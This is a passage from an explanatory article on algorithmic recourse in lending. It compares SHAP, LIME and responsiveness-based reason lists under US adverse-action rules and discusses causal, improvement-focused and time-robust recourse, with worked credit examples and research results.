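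No type of model is best in every case. On the heloc data, XGBoost left fewer people without recourse than the random forest did, and both had an AUC of about 0.78, so a lender could choose XGBoost with almost no loss of accuracy. The true shares of people without recourse may be higher, since individuals face obstacles that do not apply to everyone.

The study also revealed a weakness in the original integer program. When the researchers gave it only simple limits for the HELOC data, such as which features can only rise and which must be whole numbers, it appeared to find recourse for about 99% of the people whom logistic regression refused, although 22.2% had none. The simple limits left out links between features, such as that a person cannot add years of account history without getting older. Leaving out a constraint can only make recourse look easier. A proof that no action exists therefore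 still holds with the missing constraints added, but a recommended action may turn out to be impossible.

Complete lists are possible only for features with a limited number of values. *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to continuous features by sampling reachable profiles at random. As with anchors, even if about 300 samples all get the same prediction, up to 1% of reachable profiles may get a different one, and one of these could work for the applicant.

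### Classifiers that depend on a prompt

Some newer models make predictions about people without any training on the task. The user puts a few dozen past cases with known outcomes into the prompt, along with the new case, and the model infers the pattern. This is called in-context learning. It makes recourse harder to define because changing the examples can change the classifier. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines recourse relative to a given set of examples.

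Two of the earlier results provably carry over to a simplified, single-layer model. One actionable feature gives everyone recourse when the features have no limits, but one immutable feature may prevent recourse when they do. The model's score is a weighted sum of the new case's features, so the arguments for linear classifiers apply almost unchanged. As the number of examples grows, the best action approaches the one for an ordinary linear model. The proofs do not cover full-scale language models, which are much more complicated.

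Dong and colleagues' search method picks a small group of features, tries changes to them, and then favours the features that brought the most progress. With 32 examples in the prompt, it found a successful change for everyone in three datasets when the classifier was TabPFN-2.5, a model designed for tables. With GPT-4o, it succeeded for 99%, 78% and 71% of people. The search cannot prove that no successful change exists, so the remaining people may still have had recourse.

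When the researchers drew new examples for the prompt, the success rate and average cost changed little. These averages do not show whether one person's advice would still work after the lender replaced its examples. Retraining an ordinary model creates the same problem, which *ElliCE* addresses by looking for changes that work for a whole family of almost equally accurate models. For linear models, a changed profile x has to satisfy

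score(x) − √(2ε xᵀH⁻¹x) ≥ t

where t is the pass mark, ε is how much worse than the best model a rival may fit the data, and the matrix H measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights change. The square root acts as a safety margin. It is larger for profiles on which the rival models disagree more, so the applicant has to do more in exchange for advice that is more likely to last.

### Changing the model instead of the explanation

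No explanation can give A or C an action that works, but the lender can change the model. In their first experiment, Ustun and colleagues traced the lack of recourse to one immutable feature, which recorded whether a customer had ever defaulted. They suggest replacing it with a feature that records whether the customer has defaulted recently, but they did not retrain the model to test this. If the invented lender counted only defaults in the last five years, A and C would both qualify once their defaults were more than five years old, provided C also raised their income.

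Often no single feature fixes a prediction, but a combination of immutable features can. Lawless and colleagues searched for confined regions in three datasets, each with fewer than 50 features, and found at least 100 regions in each dataset.

A lender could go further and drop immutable features altogether, but one good reason to keep some of them is accuracy. In an example from Ustun and colleagues, the chance of repayment depends on how many favourable features a person has, and only people with all of them are more likely than not to repay. The most accurate possible classifier, which has the same form as the invented lender, then refuses everyone who lacks any of these features, so anyone who lacks an immutable one has no recourse.

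Another reason is resistance to manipulation. Cheon and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a model that detects automated Twitter accounts, whose owners want them to pass as human.

| Choice of model | AUC | Predictions an account could alter by gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, ignoring gaming | 0.763 | 60.0% |
| Immutable features only | 0.570 | 0% |
| Most accurate of those that passed a test for gaming | 0.727 | 9.9% |

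Using only immutable features prevented gaming completely, but the resulting model was not much better than guessing. Testing many models and keeping a good one worked much better, but the test has to be realistic. When the researchers used a simplified description of what accounts can do, they chose a model that appeared impossible to game, but accounts could alter 57.1% of its predictions.

Lenders also face manipulation. If an applicant changes a feature without becoming more likely to repay, the lender may lose money and the applicant may end up with a debt they can't afford. But Kothari and colleagues point out that a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so applicants who can do nothing to reverse a refusal never get the chance to show that the model is wrong.

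The case against immutable features is strongest when they override everything else. Lawless and colleagues cite a British model for allocating donor livers that excluded all young patients, however ill they were. Cheon and colleagues trained a model on 29,400 defendants from New York State to predict re-arrest within three years. As in the Pennsylvania audit, they then tested whether clearing defendants' criminal records would change the predictions. For 17.3% of those predicted to be re-arrested, it did not. The main causes were age at release and a feature for drug abuse, and the researchers conclude that removing these two features would largely solve the problem.

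The third feasibility result suggests a compromise for lenders. An immutable feature prevents recourse only if its weight is too large for the applicant to offset by changing other features. A lender could therefore keep the feature to preserve the model's accuracy, check how many refused applicants cannot change their prediction, and reduce the feature's influence if there are too many.

### Training a model to rely less on age

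In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) reduce that influence during training. At regular intervals, their software generates counterfactual explanations for the unfinished model, compares them with real people who have the desired outcome, and penalises the model for differences between the two. The software treats any difference in an immutable feature, such as age, as zero, so the model has to distinguish the classes through the other features. It also trains the model to resist small, misleading changes to the data.

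The researchers prove that for linear classifiers, under certain assumptions about the data, this makes the protected feature less influential relative to the others. They then test neural networks. These are the results for four real datasets with age as the protected feature. Cost is the distance between a person's profile and the nearest successful profile the search found, and sensitivity measures how much age contributes to predictions.

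| Dataset | Change in cost | Sensitivity to age: ordinary, new method | Searches that found a change: ordinary, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult (income) | −4%, not significant | 0.74, 0.48 | 99%, 70% |
| California housing | −44% | 0.05, 0.04 | 100%, 100% |
| Credit card default | +18% | 0.20, 0.00 | 100%, 74% |
| givemecredit | −66% | 0.16, 0.71 | 100%, 97% |

The two credit datasets, which Ustun and colleagues also used, give contradictory results. On the credit card data, the model stopped using age, but recourse required larger changes. On givemecredit, recourse required much smaller changes, although the model relied more on age and its accuracy fell substantially. These comparisons leave out people for whom the search found no change, and on two datasets there were many more of them under the new method. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that longer searches would find more changes.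 That may be true, but without a method that can prove that no feasible change would alter a prediction, nobody knows how many of these people have recourse.

Proxies are a more basic difficulty. Even if a developer protects age, the model can use features that carry much of the same information, such as length of credit history. Because such features can change, the developer has no obvious reason to protect them. The proof for linear classifiers assumes that features are uncorrelated within each class, which rules out most proxies.

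Someone also has to decide which features the model should use more. Altmeyer and colleagues warn that education and type of employment may be harder to change for disadvantaged people. A model that relies on these features instead of age could give everyone recourse in principle, but the required changes could be hardest for the people with the fewest resources to make them.

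## Credit refusal letters that list the most important features

Lenders in the United States must explain credit refusals, but they don't have to send applicants anything like a flipset. The usual letter gives a reason list of up to four features, such as "income" or "length of residence", with no amounts. Such a list fails the strict test of actionability, but it could still help if changing the listed features could get the applicant approved, so its usefulness depends largely on how lenders choose them.

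### What American law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and a federal rule called Regulation B sets out the details. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official commentary on the regulation. The part on refusals, *Comment for 1002.9*, gives a lender 30 days after the application is complete to notify the applicant. It does not fix the number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored.

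A lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". In the commentary's example, a letter may give the reason as "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most people could guess that the period was too short. The commentary also uses "age of automobile" as an example of a reason that lenders must disclose even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. The applicant can't tell from those words whether the car is too old or too new.

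The commentary describes two acceptable ways for lenders that use a scoring system to choose the reasons they give. Both select the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. The average can be taken over applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or over all applicants. Lenders may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results. Neither of the two described methods depends on whether the applicant can change a factor.

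Suppose the invented lender gives one point for each of its three conditions and requires all three points. Compared with people who just pass, C is one point short on income and one on past default, so C's letter would list both. B's letter would list income and open loans. C's letter is better than the anchor C received earlier, which mentioned only income, but it does not show that the default alone is enough for a refusal. C might therefore still hope that a high enough income would make up for the default.

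The commentary also forbids a lender to leave out a principal reason, so the lender can't drop the past default from C's letter just because C can't change it. If a single factor, such as bankruptcy or being a minor, leads to automatic refusal, the lender must disclose it.

Some applicants receive a second list under another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. A lender that used a credit score must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about the applicant. This list is useful because people can change a credit score only by changing the features it is calculated from. However, it does not replace the first list, since the reasons for a low score may differ from the lender's reasons for refusing the loan.

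### The withdrawn guidance on algorithms

The CFPB issued two circulars about how these duties apply to newer models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concerned refusals based on complex algorithms. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders that ticking a reason on the checklist in the regulation's sample forms is enough only if it is specific and was a principal reason for the refusal.

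*Withdrawn Guidance*, a list on the CFPB's website, gives 12 May 2025 as the withdrawal date for both circulars. This removed the bureau's interpretation but left the Act, the regulation and the commentary in place. A lender that uses a neural network must still disclose the factors the network actually scored.

The bureau amended Regulation B in 2026, effective 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes, none of them to refusal letters, but one may affect what applicants can do with a letter. The regulation no longer recognises disparate impact, the principle that a neutral-looking practice can be discriminatory because of its effects. An applicant who learns that a stand-in for race counted against her now has weaker grounds to contest the refusal under this regulation.

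*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reports that the CFPB issued Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026, which holds lenders responsible for giving specific and accurate reasons however complex their models are. The report is unconfirmed, and Liput runs a company that sells risk-management services, so a lender should find the circular itself before relying on this report.

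### How SHAP and LIME choose the reasons

The commentary's two methods assume that a lender can see how many points each feature earned, but a model made of hundreds of decision trees has no separate points for each feature. The methods SHAP and LIME calculate a similar score for each feature in any model.

SHAP starts from the average prediction for all applicants. It then reveals one applicant's features one at a time and records how much each changes the expected prediction. The size of each change depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders. This average is a Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. With many features there are too many orders to try, so the software estimates the average.

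The invented lender is small enough for an exact calculation. With the same mix of applicants as in the anchor example, the average chance of approval is 0.9 (no default) × 0.5 (high enough income) × 0.8 (few enough loans) = 36%. Suppose the software reveals C's features in the order loans, income, default. C's one loan raises the expected chance to 45%, the low income cuts it to zero, and the default then makes no difference. If the default comes before income, the default cuts the chance to zero and the income makes no difference. Averaging each feature's effect over all six orders gives the following scores.

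| Applicant | Past default | Income | Open loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.615 | +0.195 | +0.060 |
| B | +0.013 | −0.187 | −0.187 |
| C | −0.195 | −0.195 | +0.030 |

Each row adds up to −0.36, apart from rounding, because each applicant went from a 36% chance to none. C's income and C's default receive the same score. This divides the blame fairly, but it doesn't help C decide what to do, because C would be refused at any income.

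LIME creates altered copies of the applicant, gets the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear model that gives more weight to the closest copies. The linear model's coefficients become the feature scores. These scores describe how the prediction tends to vary among copies close to the applicant, but they don't show whether a change the applicant could make would be large enough to reach approval.

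Lenders have good reasons to use these methods. Both work with any model and rank every feature, and software can turn the top four into stock phrases for a letter. SHAP is also close to what the commentary already allows. If a score is a weighted sum of independent features, the SHAP value of feature j is

φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − average of xⱼ)

which is how far the applicant's points for that feature lie above or below the average for all applicants. That is the commentary's second comparison, so SHAP extends an accepted method to models without a scorecard. Cheon and colleagues report that lenders have adopted the practice widely and that it has a reputation as a principled way to find "principal reasons". Their objection is that it often produces what they call reasons without recourse.

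### The responsiveness score

Cheon and colleagues propose choosing features by what would happen if the applicant changed them. The responsiveness score of feature j for a person x is the share of feasible changes to that feature that lead to the desired prediction:

μⱼ(x) = P( f(x + a) = approval, given that a is a feasible change to feature j )

The person acts on only one feature, though changing it may also change other features linked to it. To calculate the score, the software runs the classifier on a reachable set, as in the previous section, but this set includes only the points the person can reach by acting on that feature.

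The paper's example is an applicant aged 24 with three loans and no guarantor, whom a model refuses.

| Feature | Profiles within reach | Prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of loans | 2 loans; 1 loan; 0 loans | Approve; refuse; approve | 2/3 |
| Guarantor | Has a guarantor | Approve | 1 |
| Age | None | None | 0 |

A letter based on these scores would list the guarantor and the number of loans and leave out age. Finding a guarantor is certain to work. Paying off loans works if the applicant pays off one or all three, but not if she pays off two, and she could not learn this from the letter.

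The score equals the probability of success for someone who picks a feasible change at random. Cheon and colleagues argue that it is therefore the best basis for a list without amounts. But applicants do not choose at random; they try small changes before large ones. The score also depends heavily on the limits set for each change. Consider an applicant to the invented lender with an income of 30,000, one open loan and a clean record, who needs an income of 40,000 for approval. If the software limits income to 35,000, the score is 0. With a limit of 50,000 it is 1/2, and with a limit of a million it is 99%, though the applicant's real prospects are the same each time. Cheon and colleagues suggest income limits as high as a billion.

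When every feature scores zero, either the prediction is fixed or the person has to change several features together to alter it. A and C have fixed predictions and B would have to change several features, so none of them would receive a list. Cheon and colleagues suggest that lenders withhold explanations of fixed predictions and alert developers or regulators. They also suggest warning people like B that changing one feature will not be enough.

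### Four-reason lists on three lending datasets

Cheon and colleagues tested how often ordinary reason lists help, using three datasets: german, givemecredit and heloc, which the credit-scoring company FICO released. They trained logistic regression, XGBoost and random forest models on 80% of each dataset. For every refused applicant, they used SHAP, LIME and responsiveness scores to produce lists of up to four features, as the bureau advises. They sorted continuous features into brackets, such as monthly income above 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000, so they could check every possible change.

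The best possible list can help only people who could succeed by changing one feature.

| Dataset | Model | Fixed prediction | One feature is enough | Several features needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heloc | Logistic regression | 22.2% | 41.0% | 36.8% |
| heloc | Random forest | 31.3% | 31.7% | 37.0% |
| heloc | XGBoost | 53.1% | 25.3% | 21.6% |
| german | Logistic regression | 7.4% | 74.2% | 18.3% |
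| german | Random forest | 28.6% | 48.0% | 23.4% |
| german | XGBoost | 11.8% | 68.2% | 20.0% |
| givemecredit | Logistic regression | 15.6% | 72.4% | 12.0% |
| givemecredit | Random forest | 0.2% | 93.2% | 6.6% |
| givemecredit | XGBoost | 11.5% | 76.0% | 12.5% |

The three heloc models are almost equally accurate, with AUCs between 0.785 and 0.790, but XGBoost gave fixed predictions to more than twice as many refused people as logistic regression did. Kothari and colleagues trained an XGBoost model on the same dataset that gave fixed predictions to only 22.3% of refused people, although their figures for the other two model types match the ones here exactly. The type of model therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much recourse people have, and a lender has to check the particular model it intends to use.

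With logistic regression on the heloc data, 92.7% of LIME lists and 77.3% of SHAP lists contained no feature that could get the applicant approved on its own. For 59.0% of refused applicants, no such feature existed (22.2% had fixed predictions and 36.8% needed to change several features together), so no method could have failed less often than that. Among the other 41.0%, SHAP listed at least one useful feature for just over half, and LIME for fewer than one in five.

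People with fixed predictions also received lists. One SHAP list for such a person included the average age of their accounts and the share of their revolving credit in use. No feasible improvement would have changed the prediction, even though both features look like things a borrower could improve over time.

The lists based on responsiveness scores contained only useful features, with an average of 2.3 per list for the heloc logistic regression model. The software builds these lists to include only useful features, so the result is not evidence that applicants would do better with them. The comparison does show that choosing features by importance often gives a different list from choosing them by responsiveness.

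### Why deleting the unchangeable features barely helps

Cheon and colleagues also tested a remedy, removing every feature that people cannot change and listing the four most important of the rest. For the logistic regression models, the table gives the share of lists with no useful feature. "Lowest possible" is the share of refused applicants for whom no single change would be enough.

| Dataset | Changeable features | Lowest possible | SHAP: before, after deletion | LIME: before, after deletion |
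|---|---|---|---|---|
| heloc | 31 of 43 | 59.0% | 77.3%, 70.3% | 92.7%, 76.8% |
| german | 9 of 36 | 25.8% | 100.0%, 65.1% | 91.7%, 59.4% |
| givemecredit | 13 of 23 | 27.6% | 46.8%, 33.1% | 65.5%, 56.0% |

Deleting the unchangeable features from SHAP's lists lowered their failure rate by only seven percentage points on the heloc data. Most of the lists that still failed were for the 59.0% of people whom no single change can help. There was also little to delete, because the researchers classed 31 of the 43 features as changeable. Deletion helped far more on the german data, where they classed only nine features as changeable. All of SHAP's original lists failed there, and about two thirds still failed after deletion.

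The filter removes features that nobody can change, but does not check whether changing the others would be enough. An important, changeable feature can still be unable to make up the applicant's shortfall, in some cases because the applicant has already reached the best value for it. After filtering, only 0.2% of SHAP's heloc lists consisted entirely of useful features.

Deleting a feature can also make a letter worse. C's original list contains past default and income. If the default is removed, only income remains, and C gets the same misleading advice as from the anchor, without the one fact that might have stopped C from following it. Removing the default would also breach the commentary's ban on leaving out principal reasons.

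### Odd amounts and unexpected directions

Even a responsive feature can mislead people if the letter doesn't give the amount or direction of change. Cheon and colleagues trained another XGBoost model on the givemecredit data, using exact values instead of brackets. For each of the 23,459 people it refused, they tested 500 random changes to each actionable feature.

One applicant was using 99% of the available credit. The model would approve this person if utilisation fell below 50.4% or to between 65.1% and 67.7%. Cutting it to 66% would therefore lead to approval, but cutting it to 55% would not. An applicant who made the larger cut could not have learned from the word "utilisation" in a refusal letter that the smaller one would have worked.

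Monthly income appeared in 48.1% of the SHAP lists and was responsive in 20.6% of those cases. In 10.7% of cases, only a lower income would lead to approval. One applicant earning 4,100 a month could get the loan only by earning at least 581 less, but a refusal letter that listed "income" would probably lead that applicant to try to earn more.

Fewer than 7% of the lists from SHAP and LIME contained at least one feature that was responsive, kept working beyond some threshold, and had to change in the direction people would expect. No list consisted entirely of such features.

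Adding directions and amounts would make these letters accurate, but a letter that advises someone to take a pay cut is mainly evidence of a bad model. This model had an AUC of 0.937 on its training data and 0.830 on new data, which suggests that it had learned some accidental patterns. A lender could instead use a model whose score can only rise with income. Logistic regression with income as a single feature removes the gaps between incomes that would be approved, though a developer still has to check that the weight has the right sign.

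### What the scores depend on

Cheon and colleagues include only constraints that they consider indisputable. Missing constraints can make recourse look easier than it is, so a feature that appears responsive may not be for a particular person. Someone caring for a relative, for instance, may be unable to work longer hours.

Constraints can also be too strict, making a prediction seem fixed when the applicant could change it. For the german data, the researchers treated the amount and duration of the loan as unchangeable, but Ustun and colleagues let applicants in the same dataset change both. Whether an applicant may revise the request depends on the lender's policy, so some of the 7.4% with fixed predictions might have recourse.

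The score considers one feature at a time, which suits a letter that lists alternatives, since the applicant can choose any of them. But in the heloc example, this excludes 36.8% of refused applicants, who have recourse but need to know which changes to combine. A flipset would serve them better. The score also assumes that the effects of a change on other features are certain. Cheon and colleagues say the method could handle probable effects, but that such assumptions are hard to verify for one person.

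The paper presents responsiveness scores as a drop-in replacement for SHAP and LIME in meeting legal requirements. This is doubtful under the American commentary. The law requires lenders to give the reasons for a refusal, and the most responsive features may have contributed little to it. In the paper's example, the lack of a guarantor might be a minor factor and the number of loans the main one. Withholding an explanation from people with fixed predictions would be even harder to justify, because they are entitled to the principal reasons and may want to contest them. A lender could avoid both problems by sending the required list of reasons along with a separate list of changes that would lead to approval.

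### Why advice cannot always vary smoothly

People also commonly want explanations to be robust, meaning that applicants who differ only slightly should get similar explanations. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no method can always provide both robustness and recourse.

Their theorem concerns attributions, which give each feature a positive or negative number, as SHAP and LIME do. An attribution method is recourse sensitive if, for everyone who has a successful feasible change, the numbers point in the direction of such a change, whatever their overall size. The method is robust if the numbers vary continuously with the person's features. The theorem states that, under mild conditions, for any way of measuring success in terms of the old and new predictions, there is a continuous model for which no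 attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust.

In the credit utilisation case, for example, suppose a group of applicants differ from that person only in utilisation, and each can raise or lower it by at most 10 percentage points. The model refuses those whose utilisation is between 50.4% and 65.1% and approves those just outside this range.

1. An applicant at 52% can succeed only by using less credit, so the attribution must be negative.
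2. An applicant at 64% can succeed only by using more, so the attribution must be positive.
3. If the attribution varies without jumps, it must be zero for some applicant in between.
4. Every applicant in between can succeed by moving one way or the other, so a zero is not allowed.

The method must therefore either change its advice abruptly at some point or fail at least one applicant. If it recommends the nearest approved value, the advice flips at a utilisation of about 57.8%, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of that point get opposite advice that is correct for each of them. An American reason list avoids this jump because both letters just say "utilisation", but they don't tell the applicants whether to raise or lower it.

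Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the problem using a website that rejects profile pictures if the person and the background are too similar in brightness. In one rejected picture, the two had the same average brightness, so making the background either darker or lighter would have helped. SHAP, LIME and two gradient-based methods all gave every pixel the same value. A user who followed these explanations would have changed the whole picture evenly, leaving the contrast as it was.

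The theorem does not apply to every model. The approved profiles form a convex region if every point on a straight line between two approved profiles is also approved. Fokkema and colleagues prove that each refused person then has a unique nearest approved profile, and that advice to move there varies smoothly. They assume that people can change all their features. Linear classifiers have convex approved regions, so the high failure rates of reason lists for logistic regression have other causes. The region is also convex if a model approves a middle range of one feature, but not if it refuses a middle range.

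When recourse and robustness conflict, Fokkema and colleagues prioritise recourse. They considered accepting the jumps, since the exact points where they occur are rare, but everyone near such a point has a close neighbour with very different advice. In extreme cases, that could be everyone. A more promising option is to give each person a set of successful changes instead of one. The applicants on either side of 57.8% would then get the same advice, that they could go down to 50% or up to 66%.

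## A loan applicant whose savings depend on salary

Advice to bring credit utilisation down to 50% gives an applicant a target, but whatever the applicant does to reach it may change other features as well. Karimi and colleagues illustrate this with someone who earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves an applicant if

salary + 5 × savings ≥ 225,000

This applicant scores 75,000 + 125,000 = 200,000, which is 25,000 short. If salary and savings don't affect each other, the applicant can close the gap by earning another $25,000 (a one-third raise) or by saving another $5,000.

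But people who earn more usually save more. Suppose savings rise by 30 cents for every extra dollar of salary. Each extra dollar of salary then adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 points, so a raise of $10,000 (25,000 ÷ 2.5) is enough. That is 13.3%, which the paper gives as 14%.

| Change | Salary | Savings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75,000 | 25,000 | 200,000 |
| Higher salary, savings assumed to stay the same | 100,000 | 25,000 | 225,000 |
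| Higher savings only | 75,000 | 30,000 | 225,000 |
| Higher salary, savings rise with it | 85,000 | 28,000 | 225,000 |

Software that ignores the link between salary and savings recommends a raise two and a half times as large as necessary. An applicant who got that raise would save another $7,500 and exceed the pass mark by 37,500 points.

Karimi and colleagues measured each change as a share of the feature's range in a simulated population. By that measure, saving $5,000 is about twice as large a change as getting a $10,000 raise. The raise could still be harder to get, for example if the applicant's employer has just frozen pay.

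### How a causal model predicts the effect of an action

The calculation relies on a structural causal model, which has an equation for each feature. The equation gives the feature's value in terms of the features that cause it, plus a term for everything else. The only link in this example is

savings = 0.3 × salary + U

where U covers every influence on this person's savings other than salary. The software predicts the effect of a raise in three steps:

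1. It works out U from the applicant's present situation. Since 0.3 × 75,000 = 22,500, U is 2,500.
2. It sets salary to the new value of 85,000.
3. It recalculates the features that depend on salary. Savings become 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

The equation works in one direction only. A raise increases savings, but putting $5,000 in the bank does not increase anyone's salary.

The software then searches for recourse much as it did for linear classifiers, except that it runs the classifier on the profile that results after all the knock-on effects. Karimi and colleagues prove that a person who changes only the features in a counterfactual explanation will generally end up with the profile it describes only if no other feature depends on those features. They also prove that, with a correct causal model, the easiest action is never harder than one taken directly from a counterfactual explanation.

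In the loan example the knock-on effect helps the applicant, but such effects can also cancel the benefit of a change. The paper describes a team of rice farmers whose model predicts a better yield at a higher altitude. Moving the paddy 100 metres uphill also lowers the temperature by about 1°C, so the predicted yield may not improve.

The researchers also tried the method on the German credit data. One 32-year-old man asked for $1,938 over 24 months. The best advice was to wait six years if the features were treated as independent, but with causal links it was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. Across 50 refused applicants, ignoring the links made the recommended actions require 39% more effort on average for a logistic regression model and 65% more for a decision tree. The researchers obtained the causal equations by fitting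 straight lines to the data, so these figures depend on the equations being right.

The true causal model is rarely known, and a wrong equation can produce advice that fails. If the applicant actually saves only 10 cents of each extra dollar, a $10,000 raise adds 15,000 points and the lender refuses again. The applicant would have needed a raise of about $16,700. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) therefore treats the equations as unknown and takes a probabilistic approach. Leaving out causal links does not avoid the problem, because that assumes the applicant saves none of the raise.

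### Why a feature is not an action

Even with the right equations, a person can't act directly on the advice to "raise your salary." They can look for a better-paid job, ask for a raise or work longer hours, and each option affects other features differently. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) illustrates this with a lender that considers income and length of employment. An applicant could qualify with $5,000 more income or six more months in the job.

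Suppose the lender uses a weighted sum of the two features, in which one month of employment counts as much as about $833 of income. Suppose also that the applicant has been in the job for two years.

- If the applicant moves to a job that pays $5,000 more, the length of employment falls to zero. The lost 24 months are worth $20,000 of income, so the applicant is now further from approval than before. The new job would have to pay $25,000 more.
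- If the applicant stays and receives a $2,500 raise after three months, that is enough, because the three months count for the other $2,500.

The explanation "with $5,000 more income, you would have received the loan" is correct, but an applicant who changes jobs would need a larger increase than that, and one who stays would need a smaller one.

Choosing which feature to mention is also hard. Software that searches for the smallest change has to convert between dollars of income and years in the job, and developers usually base the conversion on the spread of values in the training data. A year in the job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, so the two lenders could give the same person different advice. Neither figure reflects how hard the changes are for that person.

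Lenders also set interest rates, so the prediction may be more complicated than approval or refusal. The changes that would get someone an expensive loan may differ from those that would get them a cheap one. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender could choose to explain how to qualify for whichever loan earns it the most money, and the applicant might not realise that any other loan was available.

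### Changing the prediction without improving the outcome

An applicant could also raise their savings by borrowing $5,000 from relatives. Their score would reach 225,000, but they would have the same salary and a new debt. Savings helped the lender predict repayment because people with savings tend to be able to repay, but borrowed money in the account doesn't indicate that ability.

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, getting the desired prediction, from improvement, changing the real outcome that the model is supposed to predict. In its example, a hospital uses a model to estimate whether visitors without a recent test have Covid. A visitor with a cough can get in by taking cough drops but will be just as infectious, whereas a vaccination lowers the actual risk. Causal recourse of the kind described above does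 not rule out the cough drops, because its causal model includes links between features but leaves out the outcome.

Their method adds the outcome to the causal model and looks for the cheapest action a that makes a good outcome likely enough:

minimise cost(a)

subject to P( good outcome after a, given the person's current features ) ≥ γ

Here γ is a chosen level, such as 95%. Only actions on the causes of the outcome can raise this probability, so the software never recommends treating a symptom.

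The person still needs the model to recognise the improvement. Suppose the model's score after the action equals the probability of a good outcome on average, and the model accepts anyone who scores above t. Let η be the probability of acceptance. Accepted people score at most 1 and rejected people at most t, so the average score γ can be no more than η + (1 − η)t. Rearranging gives

η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

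With γ at 95% and t at 50%, at least 90% of those who follow the advice get accepted.

König and colleagues compared the new method with counterfactual explanations and ordinary causal recourse on four artificial or partly artificial datasets whose true causal equations they knew. On the three datasets where people could benefit from gaming the model, the older methods led to almost no improvement. For a model that predicts programming skill, the older methods recommended only changes such as uploading more often to the applicant's profile on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The new method recommended a degree or work experience. On the fourth dataset, where every feature was a cause of the outcome, ordinary causal recourse led to improvement about half the time.

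Real improvement took more effort. A job applicant who only wants to get past the filter might reasonably prefer the GitHub advice, which meets the first section's test of actionability. König and colleagues accept that gaming may be justified when a model performs a morally questionable task. They argue for improvement partly because it is better for the applicant too, since advice that only games the current model may not work for long.

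### Advice that expires

Lenders regularly retrain their models, so the model may change before people have had time to act on advice. When König and colleagues trained other models of similar accuracy on the same data, those models were unlikely to accept people who had followed counterfactual explanations or ordinary causal recourse. Switching models made almost no difference for people who had followed improvement-focused advice.

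Advice can also stop working when many people follow it. If many applicants add to their GitHub profiles, activity there stops being a sign of skill, and a retrained model may ignore it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) calls an explanation performatively valid if people who act on it still get the desired outcome from the best model trained after everyone has acted.

Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, study what happens when a lender deploys a scoring model and recommends changes, applicants make them, and the lender retrains on the new data. For example, an applicant might open credit card accounts they don't need in order to raise their score. The researchers prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model, one that retraining would reproduce, if applicants do not respond too strongly to the model's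 weights. On real and partly artificial credit data, lenders that took causal effects into account ended up with models that gave people less reason to manipulate features with no effect on repayment. Real loan markets are much less orderly than the theory, which assumes a linear score, a known causal graph and applicants who all follow the recommendation.

The advice can fail even if the lender never changes its model, because the applicant's circumstances can change. Suppose the applicant in the first example takes two years to get the $10,000 raise. By then rents have gone up, and people save only 25 cents of each dollar they earn. The applicant has 0.25 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $23,750 in savings and a score of 203,750. The lender refuses again, although the applicant followed the advice and the model has not changed.

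In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) simulated populations whose features follow a trend. The stronger the trend, the fewer recommendations still worked by the time people had carried them out. Adding a safety margin for uncertainty about a person's data was not enough to prevent this. Advice tailored to one person can also fail because the software calculates U from the applicant's situation today and cannot predict how events such as a broken boiler or an inheritance will change it over the next two years.

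Their remedy is to forecast how the features will change and recommend an action that should work on average for similar people at a chosen future date. The method did better in their simulations, but it depends on how good the forecast is. The loan example shows how easily a model can leave out time. Karimi and colleagues describe the 0.3 as the share of salary that home-seekers save. If that means each year's salary, the applicant saves $22,500 a year and would reach $30,000 in less than three months without a raise.

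Wachter and colleagues proposed, in an idea Barocas and colleagues discuss, that the law treat an explanation as a promise, so that the lender must approve an applicant who makes the recommended changes even if the model has changed since. König and colleagues object that if the advice only changes the model's prediction without making repayment more likely, the promise commits the lender to approving people it should expect not to repay. Advice that makes applicants more likely to repay avoids this problem, because any accurate model would predict repayment for those who follow it. König and colleagues also hold that advice should have a clear expiry date if it is not valid indefinitely. For a lender that can't establish what causes repayment, a promise with an expiry date is probably the most practical choice, since the applicant at least knows how long they have to act.

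### Letting individuals exclude features

In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues examine what happens when each person has their own list of changeable features. They distinguish two kinds of limit:

- Hard constraints determine which features this person can change at all. One applicant may be unable to increase their income, and another may be unable to manage with a smaller loan.
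- Soft constraints describe how difficult the remaining changes are for this person and how far each can go.

The researchers propose asking people before the software generates any advice. People could sort features into those they can and cannot change, rank the changeable ones by difficulty, or give each a difficulty score. Hard constraints then remove features from the search. Soft constraints become weights in the cost, so that

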